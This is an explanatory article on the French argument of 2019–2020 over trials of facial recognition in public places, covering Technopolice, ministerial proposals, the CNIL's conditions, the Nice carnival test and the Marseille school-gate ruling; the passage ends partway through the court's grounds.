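# Technopolice and French government calls to experiment with facial recognition, 2019–2020

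## Facial recognition in France when Technopolice began, in 2019

Facial recognition is software that turns a face into a numerical template and scores how closely that template matches stored ones. From October 2019 to November 2020, the French argued over whether to test it in streets and other public places. Ministers and officials, among them the digital minister Cédric O, called for a period of experiments. In French public policy, an experiment (*expérimentation*) is a use that the authorities allow for a limited time and place and evaluate before deciding whether to extend it. The independent data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), set conditions for any such experiment in November 2019. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, wanted security uses banned and pressed for this through Technopolice, a campaign it had launched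 with allied groups in September 2019.

France was already using facial recognition when Technopolice began in 2019. Police had been able to search a file of photographs by face since 2012, gates at the larger airports scanned travellers' faces, and the interior ministry was testing an identity app that required a selfie video.

### Templates, scores and thresholds

Facial recognition takes two steps, according to *La reconnaissance faciale et ses risques* (Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain, 2022), a report for the law committee of the French Senate. The software first extracts a template (*gabarit*), a numerical model of certain features of a face, from a photograph or video. It then compares this template with one or more others and gives each comparison a percentage score. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the two faces as belonging to the same person.

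The result is a probability judgement and can be wrong, because light, angle and age change how a face looks on camera, and two strangers can resemble each other. Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold for a match. A higher threshold makes the system miss more of the people it should have recognised, while a lower one makes it match more strangers.

Authentication means checking one face against one claimed identity. For example, a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares the face in front of the camera only with the template its owner stored. Identification means searching for one face among many stored faces. The Connexion's *Civil liberty groups question facial recognition France tech rollout* gives an example from 2018, when Paris police shot dead a man who had stabbed five people, one fatally. They learned who he was by photographing his face and running the picture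 through a database.

The more comparisons a facial recognition system makes, the more errors it produces. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, where the system makes a single comparison, an impostor would get through about once in 100,000 attempts. At the same error rate, a search comparing one photograph with eight million others would wrongly match about 80 strangers. Identification systems therefore usually return a list of candidates, which a person has to sort through.

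Identification can run on live camera images, which is called real-time facial recognition, or later on a recorded image. Where the template is stored also matters, because people can decline to present a passport or phone that contains their template but cannot withhold one held in a police database.

Many "intelligent" cameras do not recognise faces. Algorithmic video surveillance is software that detects events or behaviour in camera images, with or without identifying anyone. The railway company SNCF, for instance, has tested software that tracks people through a crowd by their clothes. Technopolice also opposed this kind of software, so its dispute with the authorities was always about more than facial recognition.

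### The TAJ, PARAFE and Alicem

The most important system was the TAJ (*Traitement des antécédents judiciaires*), the police file of suspects and victims. A government decree of May 2012 created it and allowed the police and the gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of rural France, to store photographs in a form that facial recognition software can search. The provision on searchable photographs covers only suspects and people whose death or disappearance is under investigation.

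*Les enjeux de l’utilisation d’images de sécurité dans le domaine public* (Gosselin and Latombe, 2023), a report for the National Assembly's law committee, describes how investigators search the TAJ using facial recognition. An investigator loads a photograph, and the software picks out people in the file who might match it. The investigator looks through these candidates, and a positive match goes into an official record. Officers start these searches on their own initiative, without asking a magistrate first. The report mistakenly classes the TAJ as authentication. By the CNIL definition it quotes, looking for one face among millions is identification.

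By 2022 the software returned at most 200 candidates, each with a score of at least 40%, according to Daubresse and colleagues. This low threshold suits a tool for generating leads, since an officer is supposed to make the identification, but it also means that nearly all the faces on a full list belong to people unconnected to the case.

A 2018 parliamentary report put the number of photographs in the file at about eight million. The Connexion gives the number of searches in 2019 as 375,747, which it attributes to a parliamentary report it does not name. The rounded figure of 375,000, or more than 1,000 a day, has better support. It appears in La Quadrature du Net's *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022) and in a deputy's written question, published by the Assemblée nationale in 2026, which traces it to an interior ministry document that the investigative outlet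 Disclose had reported on. Use then grew, and in 2021 the police made 498,871 searches and the gendarmerie about 117,000. The judicial police thought that a technical upgrade in 2019 might explain the rise. These figures count all searches, whether or not they identified anyone.

The TAJ works on recorded images. Pascale Léglise, the interior ministry's head of legal affairs, told Gosselin and Latombe in 2023 that officers could not use it to analyse a live video stream. In 2019 France had no permanent system of real-time facial recognition in the street, and its only large facial recognition trial had been at the Nice carnival that February and March.

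PARAFE is the system of automatic gates at French borders. It dates from 2010, and the border police began installing the present gates in 2017. A traveller puts a biometric passport into a reader, the gate photographs the traveller's face, and the software authenticates the traveller by comparing this picture with the one on the passport's chip. The system keeps neither image. Travellers can choose to go to a booth with a border guard instead. One officer can supervise five gates, whereas each booth needs its own officer, so the gates let the police use fewer officers. By 2022 there were 217 gates, at airports, stations and on both sides of the Channel tunnel.

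A decree of 13 May 2019 authorised Alicem, an interior ministry phone app meant to give people a secure digital identity for online public services. To open an account, users filmed themselves smiling, turning their head and blinking, in a random order, and the app compared a still from the video with the photograph on the chip of their passport or residence permit. This too was authentication, and far less intrusive than a search of the TAJ, but there was no other way to sign up. In an opinion of October 2018, the CNIL had objected that people who must accept facial recognition to get a service do not consent freely. It had proposed alternatives such as a visit to a town hall or a video call with an official, but the government issued the decree without them.

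### The law, and the CNIL's powers after 2018

The law on personal data, which the European Union had just rewritten, governed facial recognition in France. No French law dealt with the technology specifically.

Most uses of facial recognition fell under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018. The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive and forbids processing them to identify people, except in listed cases. These include explicit consent, which is the easiest exception for companies to use, a person's vital interests, and important public interests.

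Policing came under a separate text, EU Directive 2016/680, known as the Police directive. Its Article 10 allows the police to identify people by biometric data only in cases of "absolute necessity" (*nécessité absolue*), with appropriate safeguards for the people concerned. The police also need a legal basis in EU or national law, unless they are protecting someone's vital interests or the person has plainly made the data public. France copied the test of absolute necessity into Article 88 of its data protection act. A later lawsuit concerned whether the TAJ passed that test.

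To use facial recognition on people who had not consented, the state needed a specific law passed by Parliament or a specific decree issued by the government. The difference matters a great deal politically, because a decree does not need a vote in Parliament. Facial recognition in the TAJ rests on the 2012 decree, so Parliament never voted on it.

The CNIL's role had also changed. According to Technopolice's 2022 complaint against the interior ministry, biometric systems run for the state needed a decree until 2018, and all others needed the CNIL's authorisation. In February 2018, the CNIL authorised the online bank Boursorama to check new customers by facial recognition. The GDPR ended this system three months later. Companies could now start using biometric systems on their own responsibility, and the CNIL would step in afterwards, typically because someone had alerted it. As a result,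 Daubresse and colleagues point out, nobody has a full picture of the commercial uses.

The state still had to consult the CNIL and send it an impact assessment describing the risks to the people concerned. But the government could go ahead against the CNIL's advice, as it did with Alicem. The CNIL could warn an organisation that a planned system would be illegal. It could also issue fines, and in January 2019 it fined Google 50 million euros over targeted advertising. However, it could not veto a decree, which limited how far its conditions of November 2019 could bind a government determined to run a trial.

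### The launch of Technopolice

By 2019, La Quadrature du Net had campaigned for more than ten years on net neutrality, online censorship and state surveillance. In 2018, its members began using the French right of access to administrative documents to obtain tenders and specifications for municipal surveillance projects. Marseille and Nice, for instance, planned to pool data from the police, fire service, social services and cameras, partly to forecast where and when crime was likely. Technopolice grew out of this research, according to the association's annual report, *Bilan d'activités 2019* (2020). The campaign opened in September 2019 with a conference in Nice and a manifesto signed by about thirty organisations.

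The manifesto, which Technopolice has also published in English, is about packages of urban security technology sold as "Safe City" projects. It begins with examples from around the country. Police forces in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris were testing automated video analysis. A start-up was working with the city of Saint-Étienne to install microphones that would alert the police to suspicious noises. In Marseille and Nice, the defence company Thales and the utility Engie were promoting projects that ranged from recognising emotions in public to monitoring social networks.

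The signatories argue that all these form a single system, which they expect to work in two stages. First, a command centre would watch the movement of people and goods across the whole city in real time. Then, once the software flagged the behaviour of a person or group as suspicious, surveillance would narrow to them and the police would step in. The signatories predict that the system will increase discrimination, weaken social movements and automate police work, while using large amounts of public money, electricity and rare earths. They end by calling for "unyielding resistance".

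The manifesto is thin evidence. It is a call to action with no figures, and its predictions are based on "the mirror of history" and on unnamed other parts of the world. It mentions facial recognition only once, as a feature that automated video analysis makes possible. That describes what the software could do, not what the police in those four cities were doing with it. The manifesto also doesn't demand a specific law. The request for a legal ban on security uses of facial recognition came three months later, in an open letter.

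Technopolice ran a website, a database of the documents it had obtained and a public forum, where more than 400 people had registered by the end of 2019. Volunteers used the forum to organise leafleting outside one of the schools chosen for a trial of facial recognition gates, and at the annual congress of French mayors, where they proposed that mayors ban the technology in their towns. La Quadrature also shared its analyses with local groups, such as Halte au contrôle numérique in Saint-Étienne.

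La Quadrature du Net went to court over the school gates in February 2019, before the campaign had a name, and in July it challenged Alicem before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Alicem case drew little notice until October, when Bloomberg presented France as about to become the first European country to impose facial recognition on its citizens. More than a hundred press articles followed, by the association's count, just as ministers were starting to make the case for experiments.

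### Chronology, July 2019 to November 2020

- **15 July 2019:** La Quadrature du Net challenged the Alicem decree before the Conseil d'État.
- **September 2019:** Technopolice opened with a conference in Nice.
- **October 2019:** Cédric O called for experiments with facial recognition.
- **17 October 2019:** The CNIL objected to face-reading gates at two schools, an opinion that the deputy Michel-Brassart, in *Décision de la CNIL sur la reconnaissance faciale*, raised with the digital minister.
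- **15 November 2019:** The CNIL published its conditions for any experiment.
- **December 2019:** An open letter from La Quadrature du Net (2019) and its allies asked for a ban on all security uses.
- **19 December 2019:** Officials, companies and associations debated the subject at the National Assembly, at a colloquium co-organised by the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2022).
- **12 February 2020:** The justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, refused to repeal the TAJ's facial recognition provisions, in a letter that La Quadrature du Net (2020) later put before the court.
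- **27 February 2020:** The administrative court in Marseille annulled the decision to try out the school gates.
- **August 2020:** La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État to end facial recognition in the TAJ.
- **October 2020:** The Senate's law committee opened an inquiry into facial recognition.
- **4 November 2020:** The Conseil d'État upheld the Alicem decree.
- **November 2020:** Molac, Acquaviva and colleagues (2020), in *Amendement n° 1204*, proposed banning facial recognition on images from police body cameras, and the National Assembly voted the amendment down.

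## The case ministers and officials made for a trial period

The proposal for a trial period reached Parliament before any minister publicly took it up. In *Facial Recognition*, a July briefing for Parliament's science and technology office, Baichère (2019) recommended a law allowing tests of the technology under real conditions. Didier Baichère, a deputy from President Macron's party, had interviewees who included Cédric O, the CNIL, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the company that had supplied a test in Nice that February.

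Baichère wanted the tests partly to learn more about how well the technology worked. Facial recognition could be more than 99.5% reliable at the PARAFE gates, where the light is good and travellers stand still, but conditions are harder in a crowded street. He also feared that without research and testing France would come to depend on American and Chinese tech giants, even though it was home to Idemia and Gemalto, leading companies in biometrics and digital security.

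He believed that a lasting decision on which uses to authorise, regulate or prohibit could only come after such tests. Testing first ruled out an initial ban and any moratorium that would stop the tests. This is the most contestable step in his argument, because a trial can show how often the software picks out the wrong person, but people who object to being identifiable whenever they walk down a street will object even more if it works well.

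By November, Baichère was discussing a trial law with O's office, according to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale. He told his colleagues that Nice had to experiment alone, and that testing without a framework or scientists led to methodological errors. He wanted to test uses in security, crowd management at events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics, and commerce. Alongside the trials, he proposed a public consultation like the one France had held on bioethics, with online contributions, local meetings and a panel of 25 citizens chosen by lot.

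### Cédric O's three statements

In his first public statement on the subject, an interview with *Le Monde* in October 2019, O said he thought it necessary "to experiment with facial recognition so that our manufacturers can make progress". Félix Tréguer, a member of La Quadrature du Net, gives this translation in *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* and presents the line as a candid admission that the motive was economic.

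The manufacturers had a legal problem, which Annabelle Richard, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, described at the National Assembly colloquium of 19 December 2019. French law allowed public research with biometric data under certain conditions, she said, but left the position of private research unclear. Vincent Bouatou of Idemia told the same audience that experiments were an important way forward and that Europe badly lacked independent bodies able to evaluate the technology. Renaissance Numérique published the proceedings as *Reconnaissance faciale* (2020). In an interview carried in Modern Ghana's *French government wants to test facial recognition*, Martin Drago, a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, concluded that the government was trying to reassure the manufacturers.

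By the time O closed the colloquium, his argument had changed. He now wanted trials so that the public could have a rational debate. Industry and civil liberties groups disagreed about how many false matches the software produced and how well it recognised women and ethnic minorities. Speaking "à titre personnel" (in a personal capacity), he favoured trials of six months to a year, monitored by civil society, technology companies and researchers, with public results. Society would then decide which uses it accepted.

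He also argued that refusing to hold trials would not keep the technology out. Tests would go ahead outside any public framework, and commercial uses would become established before anyone had debated them. With the terrorist threat growing, he wanted the country to make its choices in relative calm rather than in an emergency, and warned that otherwise things would happen "by default or by break-in".

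This argument is serious because a government that has just suffered an attack is badly placed to judge a supplier's promises. But it holds only if the trial can produce evidence against the technology as well as for it.

O treated authentication and identification as very different problems. He said that authentication raised far fewer privacy concerns and could only happen with consent, so the main task was to regulate matters such as data storage. Identification could be done without consent, and he admitted that new laws on it could have a ratchet effect, in that it might be hard to go back once a system was in place. He had no settled view on identification at that stage.

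The difficulty of reversing a law is a problem for O's own proposal, since a trial of identification on people who have not consented also needs a law. He did not explain why a trial law would be easier to reverse than any other. In effect, he asked for trust. He said that some speakers assumed institutions would inevitably go astray, whereas he thought that the state and its institutions "are all of us" and that the task was to make them good enough. Yet he had just observed that in countries without a debate, majorities and security concerns change, and decisions follow. He meant this as a reason to hold the debate early, but it is also a reason to worry about what a later majority would do with a system that an earlier one had tested.

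Within days, O presented the trial as government policy, telling *Le Parisien* that "the government would like to open a test phase", again for six months to a year. The trial would bring feedback on different uses and on real-life performance, according to The Connexion's *France set to test facial recognition security cameras*. He saw advantages in the technology but conceded that it carried risks to public freedoms. His office gave a train station as an example of a possible site, but the government did not announce a protocol or a date and never opened the test phase.

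Between October and December, O's public reason for a trial shifted from helping French manufacturers to informing French citizens. Baichère had combined the two in July, so this was a change of emphasis more than a change of plan. But the two purposes call for different trials. A manufacturer can learn a great deal from a test with private results, and would often prefer one, whereas a trial meant to inform citizens has to make the failures public and have someone other than the manufacturer count them.

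### What the interior ministry and the police wanted

In November 2019, Marine Brenier, a deputy from the Nice area, urged Laurent Nuñez, junior minister at the interior ministry, which would use facial recognition, to legislate, saying that the Nice test had convinced the sceptics. The Assemblée nationale's *Reconnaissance faciale* records his reply that the city had been checking whether a system worked more than preparing an operational tool. Nuñez confirmed that the security forces were interested in facial recognition for detection and investigations, but said that it also put individual liberty at stake. He said the government would study it for a forthcoming White Paper on internal security and would "no doubt" proceed by experiment, as it always had with new technologies.

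Two months later the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe asked Nuñez what the protocol would be, whether public debate would come before or after the trial, and whether the government would use a decree or a law. Nuñez answered none of these questions, according to the Assemblée nationale. He said experimentation was probably the wisest way to advance while balancing protection and liberty. He said the police had in mind uses such as spotting people in advance to prevent violence, or quickly finding someone who had carried out an attack.

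In September 2019, a gendarmerie colonel, Dominique Schoenher, described the attractions of facial recognition in a note titled *Facial Recognition and Preventive Controls on the Public Highway*. CREOGN, the research centre of the gendarmerie officers' academy, published it with a disclaimer that the views were his own. Schoenher wrote that the technology would automate the basic police tasks of identifying, tracking and searching for people, and make those actions invisible. If the algorithms were free of bias, he argued, it could end years of controversy over racial profiling, because identity checks "would be permanent and apply to all".

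Opponents have often quoted that passage, with reason, because it describes what they most fear as a benefit. But Schoenher did not recommend such checks outright, and he noted that they would require a change in the case law of the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, which in 1993 found generalised, discretionary identity checks incompatible with individual freedom. In the next paragraph he warned that a state could use the technology for permanent social control, and that no country was immune to authoritarian drift.

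Schoenher's position on trials was close to O's. He argued that fear must not prevent experiments, because only they could reveal an innovation's biases and benefits, and that scientists should assess them and share the results publicly. Like Baichère, he hoped they would help French manufacturers develop "sovereign" products. But his subject was how to make facial recognition acceptable, and he described the 2023 Rugby World Cup and the 2024 Olympics as "remarkable opportunities to convince the population" of its value. Someone who runs a trial to convince people already knows what result they want. At least one senior officer therefore saw public tests partly as a means of persuasion, though this does not prove that O or Nuñez thought the same way.

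### The Nice carnival test

The only French test of facial recognition in a public street took place before any of these statements. Nice ran it during four carnival parades on 16, 19 and 20 February 2019, and described it that June in *Expérimentation reconnaissance faciale* (Ville de Nice, 2019). The company Confidentia had offered the city AnyVision, an Israeli program that could run on the city's existing cameras. The legal basis was scientific research with consent, so the test covered only part of one entrance, and carnival-goers could use other lanes.

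About fifty city employees volunteered photographs and played the people the system was meant to recognise. More than 5,000 members of the public agreed to walk through the test area and received wristbands to show their consent. The Connexion reported a much smaller test, in which the software recognised all eight volunteers. They may have been the participants in one set of scenarios, but neither account explains the difference, and the city's figure comes from the organisers.

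The first scenarios tested access control in an area closed to the public. The software had to pick out accredited staff in a queue, reject people not on the list and, in one case, match a man with a photograph taken forty years earlier. The other scenarios took place in a moving crowd, by day and by night. Volunteers played a runaway, a suicidal woman, someone banned from large gatherings and a suspected terrorist on a watch list. When a face matched, operators at the city's camera centre received an alert and directed municipal police to the person by radio. Some volunteers wore caps or sunglasses. In another scenario, identical twins entered together, and the software recognised only the one whose photograph it had.

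The city declared that it had met every objective. In its report, it did not give an error rate or say how many times it had run each scenario, how often the software had missed a volunteer, or how many passers-by it had wrongly flagged. The number of passers-by wrongly flagged matters most to the public. If the software had wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, a crowd of 5,000 would have set off about five false alerts.

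The evidence of public support is weak too. A week after the test, city volunteers questioned 821 people at the carnival, more than half of them retired. The questionnaire included the statement that the software could detect in a fraction of a second what the human eye could not. The city added together those who wanted the technology "authorised" and those who wanted it "strictly regulated", and concluded that 96.5% favoured making facial recognition permanent in the street. A person who opposed most uses could have chosen "strictly regulated".

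The CNIL had advised the city beforehand but, according to Schoenher, found that the report lacked the "scientific" quality and "technical precision" it expected. INA's *La CNIL refuse l’installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* also describes the regulator as sceptical of the results. The city nevertheless asked for a law on facial recognition within months, so that by the 2024 Olympics the police would have a mature technology they were used to.

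The Nice trial showed that the software could find cooperative people in a crowd at least some of the time, and that operators could pass alerts to officers on the ground. It could not show how the system would perform against people trying to avoid it, or how many people wanted by the police it would find. The missing error counts were a more basic failure for a trial meant to settle a public argument, because the city could have recorded them without any change in the law.

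### The 81% error rate

In the January 2020 exchange with Nuñez, Latombe said researchers at the University of Essex had put the error rate of facial recognition at 81%. The figure came from trials by the London police, who measured their own error rate at less than one in 1,000. Both figures can describe the same trials because they are calculated with different denominators.

The police divided false alerts by the number of faces scanned. The researchers looked only at the alerts, about four in five of which were not confirmed as correct. Schoenher's note gives both measures but describes the higher one as the share of people wrongly arrested after a match. This overstates wrongful arrests, because an operator can dismiss an alert before anyone stops the person, and a stop need not lead to an arrest.

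The two measures can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces, five of them belonging to wanted people, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will produce about 50 false alerts. Even if it recognises all five wanted people, about 50 of its 55 alerts, or 91%, will be wrong. A police force could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% and a critic one of 91%.

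The lower figure is the chance that the system will flag a passer-by by mistake. The higher one is the share of alerts that are wrong, which matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. It also depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there were 500 in the example instead of five, and the same software recognised them all, only about 9% of the alerts would be wrong.

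Another reason the Nice test could reveal little about policing is that the city decided how many "wanted" people walked past the cameras. In an ordinary station there may be none all day, and then every alert is false.

The London figures support O's case in one respect. The public learned how many alerts were wrong because the police ran a trial and outside researchers studied it, which is roughly what he was proposing for France. But the trial did not end the argument, since each side could cite a figure from it, and the French deputies heard only one of those figures.

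### The White Paper's three phases

The interior ministry published its White Paper on 16 November 2020, a year after Nuñez had promised it. According to *French White Paper on Internal Security Makes Several Proposals* (Christakis and Trotry, 2020), the ministry called experiments in public spaces "highly desirable" for testing the technical, operational and legal aspects of the technology. It acknowledged that error rates were still substantial despite progress, and that people would have to check the matches. It wanted to compare fixed cameras with drones and other sensors, and to try out uses such as guarding sensitive sites and finding wanted people.

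The trials would have three phases, each of which could begin only if the results of the one before were positive:

1. Volunteers would take part in a "blank" test in a restricted area, which an informed public could avoid.
2. The police would use the system under real conditions, once they had checked that errors were few enough for people to manage. Notices would warn the public, partly to find out whether the warning itself deterred anyone.
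3. The police would run a series of tests, limited in time and place, without telling the public beforehand. These would measure how much the system helped to identify "wanted or watched people".

A court or an independent authority would review the watch lists, and an independent body would have access throughout and publish its own analysis. This design was far better than the one in Nice, and it addressed part of Latombe's question about the protocol. The first phase would have tested much the same things as the carnival test, which suggests that the ministry did not consider that test conclusive.

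The phases would also have produced different kinds of knowledge. Misses can be counted reliably only with volunteers, because the organisers know when each volunteer walks past a camera, while nobody knows how many wanted people pass unnoticed in a real crowd. To learn how many wanted people the system catches, and how many false alerts police must deal with for each one, it has to be tested in real conditions. A trial would therefore have needed volunteers in the later phases too, and a comparison with what officers could have achieved without the software.

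Christakis and Trotry mention no maximum error rate or minimum number of arrests for judging a phase "positive". Without such thresholds set in advance, much depended on who judged the results, and the ministry could have declared success as easily as Nice had. The third phase could have provided the most useful evidence about policing, but only by scanning people who did not know about it and could not avoid it. A year earlier, the CNIL had insisted that any experiment be transparent to the people concerned.

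## The CNIL's conditions for any experiment, November 2019

The CNIL published its conditions on 15 November 2019, a month after Cédric O first called for trials. Its document, *Reconnaissance faciale : pour un débat à la hauteur des enjeux* ("for a debate living up to the challenges"), aimed to explain the technology, describe its risks, restate the law that any experiment would have to respect, and clarify the CNIL's own role.

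In its English summary, *Facial recognition* (CNIL, 2019), the regulator argued that the debate should determine when facial recognition is necessary in a democratic society and when it is not, rather than how to get citizens to accept a technology assumed to be necessary. Cédric O also wanted society to decide, but after a trial, whereas the CNIL wanted to rule out some uses before any trial began.

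### The risks, and why the CNIL judged each use separately

People can't replace their faces as they would a leaked password, so a thief who obtains biometric data may be able to impersonate the victim for years, or lock them out of a service. Facial recognition also gives only a probability that two faces match. Van Quathem's *French Supervisory Authority Publishes Guidance on Facial Recognition* reports a warning that the rate of false matches can vary with sex and skin colour.

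The CNIL was also concerned that a camera can capture a face at a distance and without the person's knowledge, whereas taking a fingerprint usually requires the person to touch a reader. Many databases already contain photographs to compare with the image. Daoud, Bello and Laugier (2019), in *Reconnaissance faciale*, a note for the law firm Vigo, quote the CNIL's conclusion that surveillance could move from targeting certain individuals to watching everyone in order to identify some of them. People would lose some anonymity in public even if the software never made a mistake.

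These risks are much smaller when a phone recognises its owner than when a street camera searches a crowd for a wanted person. The CNIL therefore insisted on reasoning "use by use" instead of drawing a general conclusion about facial recognition.

### The three requirements

The CNIL proposed to work with the public authorities on red lines that no project could cross, even as an experiment. To respect them, a project would have to meet a particular need for highly reliable identity checks, and its organisers would have to demonstrate that less intrusive methods were inadequate.

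The CNIL had already accepted PARAFE and Alicem on these grounds, provided that people kept control of their biometric data. Alicem is an odd example, because the CNIL had objected in 2018 that the app's users had no alternative. The CNIL presumably approved of the app's purpose rather than the terms on which the government had issued it. According to Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position*, the CNIL also gave the Nice carnival test as an acceptable use, although it had been unimpressed by the city's report. Its example of an unacceptable use was a plan for facial recognition gates at two *lycées* (upper secondary schools) in Nice and Marseille. The CNIL did not rule out searching for wanted people in a crowd, one of the uses that most interested the interior ministry.

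The CNIL's next requirement was respect for people. Experimenters had to ask for consent wherever the system made that possible, give clear information and let people withdraw "in all circumstances". The CNIL preferred systems that kept the template on a device in the person's possession. These rules suit authentication much better than identification, because a wanted person is unlikely to agree to be searched for. Without consent, a trial would need its own law or decree.

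The CNIL added that an experiment must not have the purpose or effect of accustoming people to intrusive surveillance. The condition on purpose would rule out a trial meant to win the public over, such as the one the gendarmerie colonel Dominique Schoenher had imagined for the Olympics. The condition on effect is stricter, because any long trial in a busy station is likely to get passengers used to the cameras, whatever its organisers intend. A strict reading would therefore exclude many of the trials that ministers had in mind.

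The CNIL's last requirement was a sincerely experimental method. Organisers would have to set a timetable, objectives and criteria for success, and could not assume the result. The CNIL referred them to the Conseil d'État's recent guide to experiments. It wanted to prevent the ratchet effect that O also acknowledged.

The CNIL offered to advise on the legal framework and on individual trials, and to examine their impact assessments and periodic results. It could also order changes to a system that broke the law, or stop it. But it would not help organise or run trials, since it might later have to investigate them.

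One airport project already had the CNIL's authorisation, according to Mathieu Rondel of Groupe ADP, which runs the Paris airports. Renaissance Numérique reports that he described the project at the colloquium of 19 December 2019. For a year from March 2020, volunteers would be able to drop off their bags and board by showing only their faces. A central database would hold their templates until the plane took off. Groupe ADP had discussed the plan with the CNIL for almost a year.

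Arthur Messaud, a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, doubted that passengers' consent would be free. He argued that they could refuse without a penalty only if the ordinary queue was as short and pleasant as the biometric one, but the system's whole attraction was that it saved time. Rondel replied that there was no such difference with three trial terminals, and that the CNIL had already raised equal treatment with the company. That answers the objection for the trial but not for a larger system, where a company would have to spend money to keep the ordinary queue fast.

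### Jean Lessi's defence

The CNIL's secretary general, Jean Lessi, defended its approach at the same colloquium. He said society should ask what was desirable before engineers examined what was possible, and should ask what people would accept only at the end. The CNIL would give its opinion and enforce the law but leave the final choice to politicians.

Messaud wanted the CNIL to go much further and declare "once and for all" that facial recognition was not applicable. Lessi answered drily that it was very kind of La Quadrature du Net to want to make the CNIL's work easier. He said the CNIL had not yet seen every possible use, such as by detectives working just after a crime, and would continue to rule case by case.

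Lessi had a good legal reason for judging projects case by case, since necessity and proportionality depend on what a system is for. But he had also said that the CNIL called for a debate in 2018 because projects were arriving one at a time. It feared discovering too late that the world had changed without any overall democratic choice. A regulator that judges each project separately can do little to prevent that. It might reasonably approve a border gate, then a boarding lane, then a banking app, without anyone having decided whether people should show their faces to a machine several times a day. Lessi said elected politicians should make that decision; if they did not, the CNIL would have no substitute for it.

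Companies complained about case-by-case rulings for a different reason. Dominique Legrand, president of the video surveillance industry's association, accused the CNIL of behaving like a "sniper" and said two of his members had stopped receiving orders after the press reported one of its opinions. Étienne Drouard, a lawyer at K&L Gates, said that companies struggled to work out what its decisions implied and that some gave up projects for fear of long discussions. Clearer red lines would have helped companies too, though they would have wanted different ones.

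### An outstretched hand or a lack of courage

Four days after publication, the deputy Marine Brenier told the National Assembly that the CNIL, which had rejected the school gates and a project in Saint-Étienne, had now issued recommendations "aimed at authorising" facial recognition. According to the Assemblée nationale, she told the junior interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, that the CNIL was holding out its hand to him ("Elle vous tend la main"). She added that the CNIL considered new legislation imperative. Nuñez promised a careful study but did not promise a law.

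Sylvain Steer, a member of La Quadrature du Net, drew almost the opposite conclusion. He thought the CNIL had said many interesting things about abusive uses and the end of anonymity, but that it "lacks some political courage" to take its good intuitions further, according to Biometric Update's machine translation of his remarks to TV5Monde. He felt the CNIL was trying to please both sides.

Brenier's reading is weaker than Steer's. The CNIL described how someone might run a lawful experiment but did not recommend one, and it left the decision on any new framework to the government and Parliament. She was right, though, that it had not ruled out experiments. Steer complained that the CNIL had given reasons to rule them out but had not done so. Whether that was timid depends on how much a regulator should decide. The CNIL could say that an unnecessary system was illegal, but it had no authority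 to ban a use that Parliament might lawfully allow.

Albane Gaillot, a deputy from Val-de-Marne, took a position between setting conditions for the technology and banning it. She and the other signatories of a manifesto wanted a moratorium, during which France would review existing uses and hold a citizens' debate like those it was organising on climate. At the December colloquium she said the question was why to use the technology, not only how. She asked, for instance, why the schools should not hire more supervisors.

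A moratorium would have prevented one of the dangers the CNIL had identified, that companies and cities would create new habits while citizens were still debating them. Didier Baichère, the deputy working on a trial law, objected at the colloquium that it made no sense to suspend something nobody had yet defined or discussed. Gaillot did not rule out later experiments, but she wanted the citizens' debate first. She said experiments needed a legitimate purpose, proportionality and limits, which is close to what the CNIL wanted.

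### The school gates in Nice and Marseille

In July 2016, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur authorised a memorandum with the American technology company Cisco, partly to copy projects from Nice across the region. In October 2017, about two years before the CNIL published its conditions, the council's president, Renaud Muselier, asked it for advice on the planned gates at the Ampère school in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. The correspondence appears in La Quadrature du Net's *Requête* (2019), the application that began the lawsuit.

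Muselier wrote that the gates would speed up entry and support the staff who checked pupils and visitors. When the CNIL asked for more information, the region replied that security demands were rising while successive job cuts had left fewer staff. The gates therefore look more like a substitute for employees than a response to an exceptional threat.

On 14 December 2018, the council voted to launch the trial, without waiting for the CNIL's opinion. It also approved a model agreement between the region, Cisco and each school. The system would recognise pupils by their faces at the gates and use cameras to track people inside, including occasional visitors it had not identified.

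During the debate, Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, who presented the project, told the council that once the two trials had proved the idea, "we will go very fast" towards general use by adding software to the cameras already in schools. The region had installed 1,300 cameras in its *lycées* and apprentice training centres. Estrosi had announced the result and the next step before the experiment began, so it was not a sincere experiment by the standard the CNIL set eleven months later.

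La Quadrature du Net had obtained documents on the project from the CNIL through a freedom of information request, and it published them five days after the vote. On 14 February 2019 it went to the administrative court in Marseille with the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a federation of parents and a teaching union.

The CNIL adopted its negative opinion eight months later, and it became public on 29 October. The CNIL found the gates neither necessary nor proportionate, since most of the pupils were minors and a badge check would do the same job less intrusively. In a statement quoted in AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019), it concluded that the region could not legally use them. But Politico's *French privacy watchdog says facial recognition trial in high schools is illegal* pointed out that the opinion was not binding.

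Muselier said the decision was "a century behind" and promised to submit a new application as soon as possible. Estrosi protested that both schools' governing boards had agreed to the trial. In a newspaper article on 24 December, he complained of "permanent censorship" and asked the government to reconsider the CNIL's powers. The quotation comes from *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition* (2020), an analysis published by the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble. Despite these objections, the region did not defy the CNIL by installing the gates.

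### The Marseille ruling

The region told the court that the objections to the gates no longer had any purpose, because it had been unable to run the trial without the CNIL's authorisation. The judges disagreed. The council had neither repealed nor withdrawn its decision, so they could still annul it, and on 27 February 2020 they did. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020) gives three grounds:

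- **Competence:** The region was responsible for running school buildings, but supervising pupils was a matter for head teachers. It had launched the trial itself and so exceeded its powers, even if the schools had agreed.
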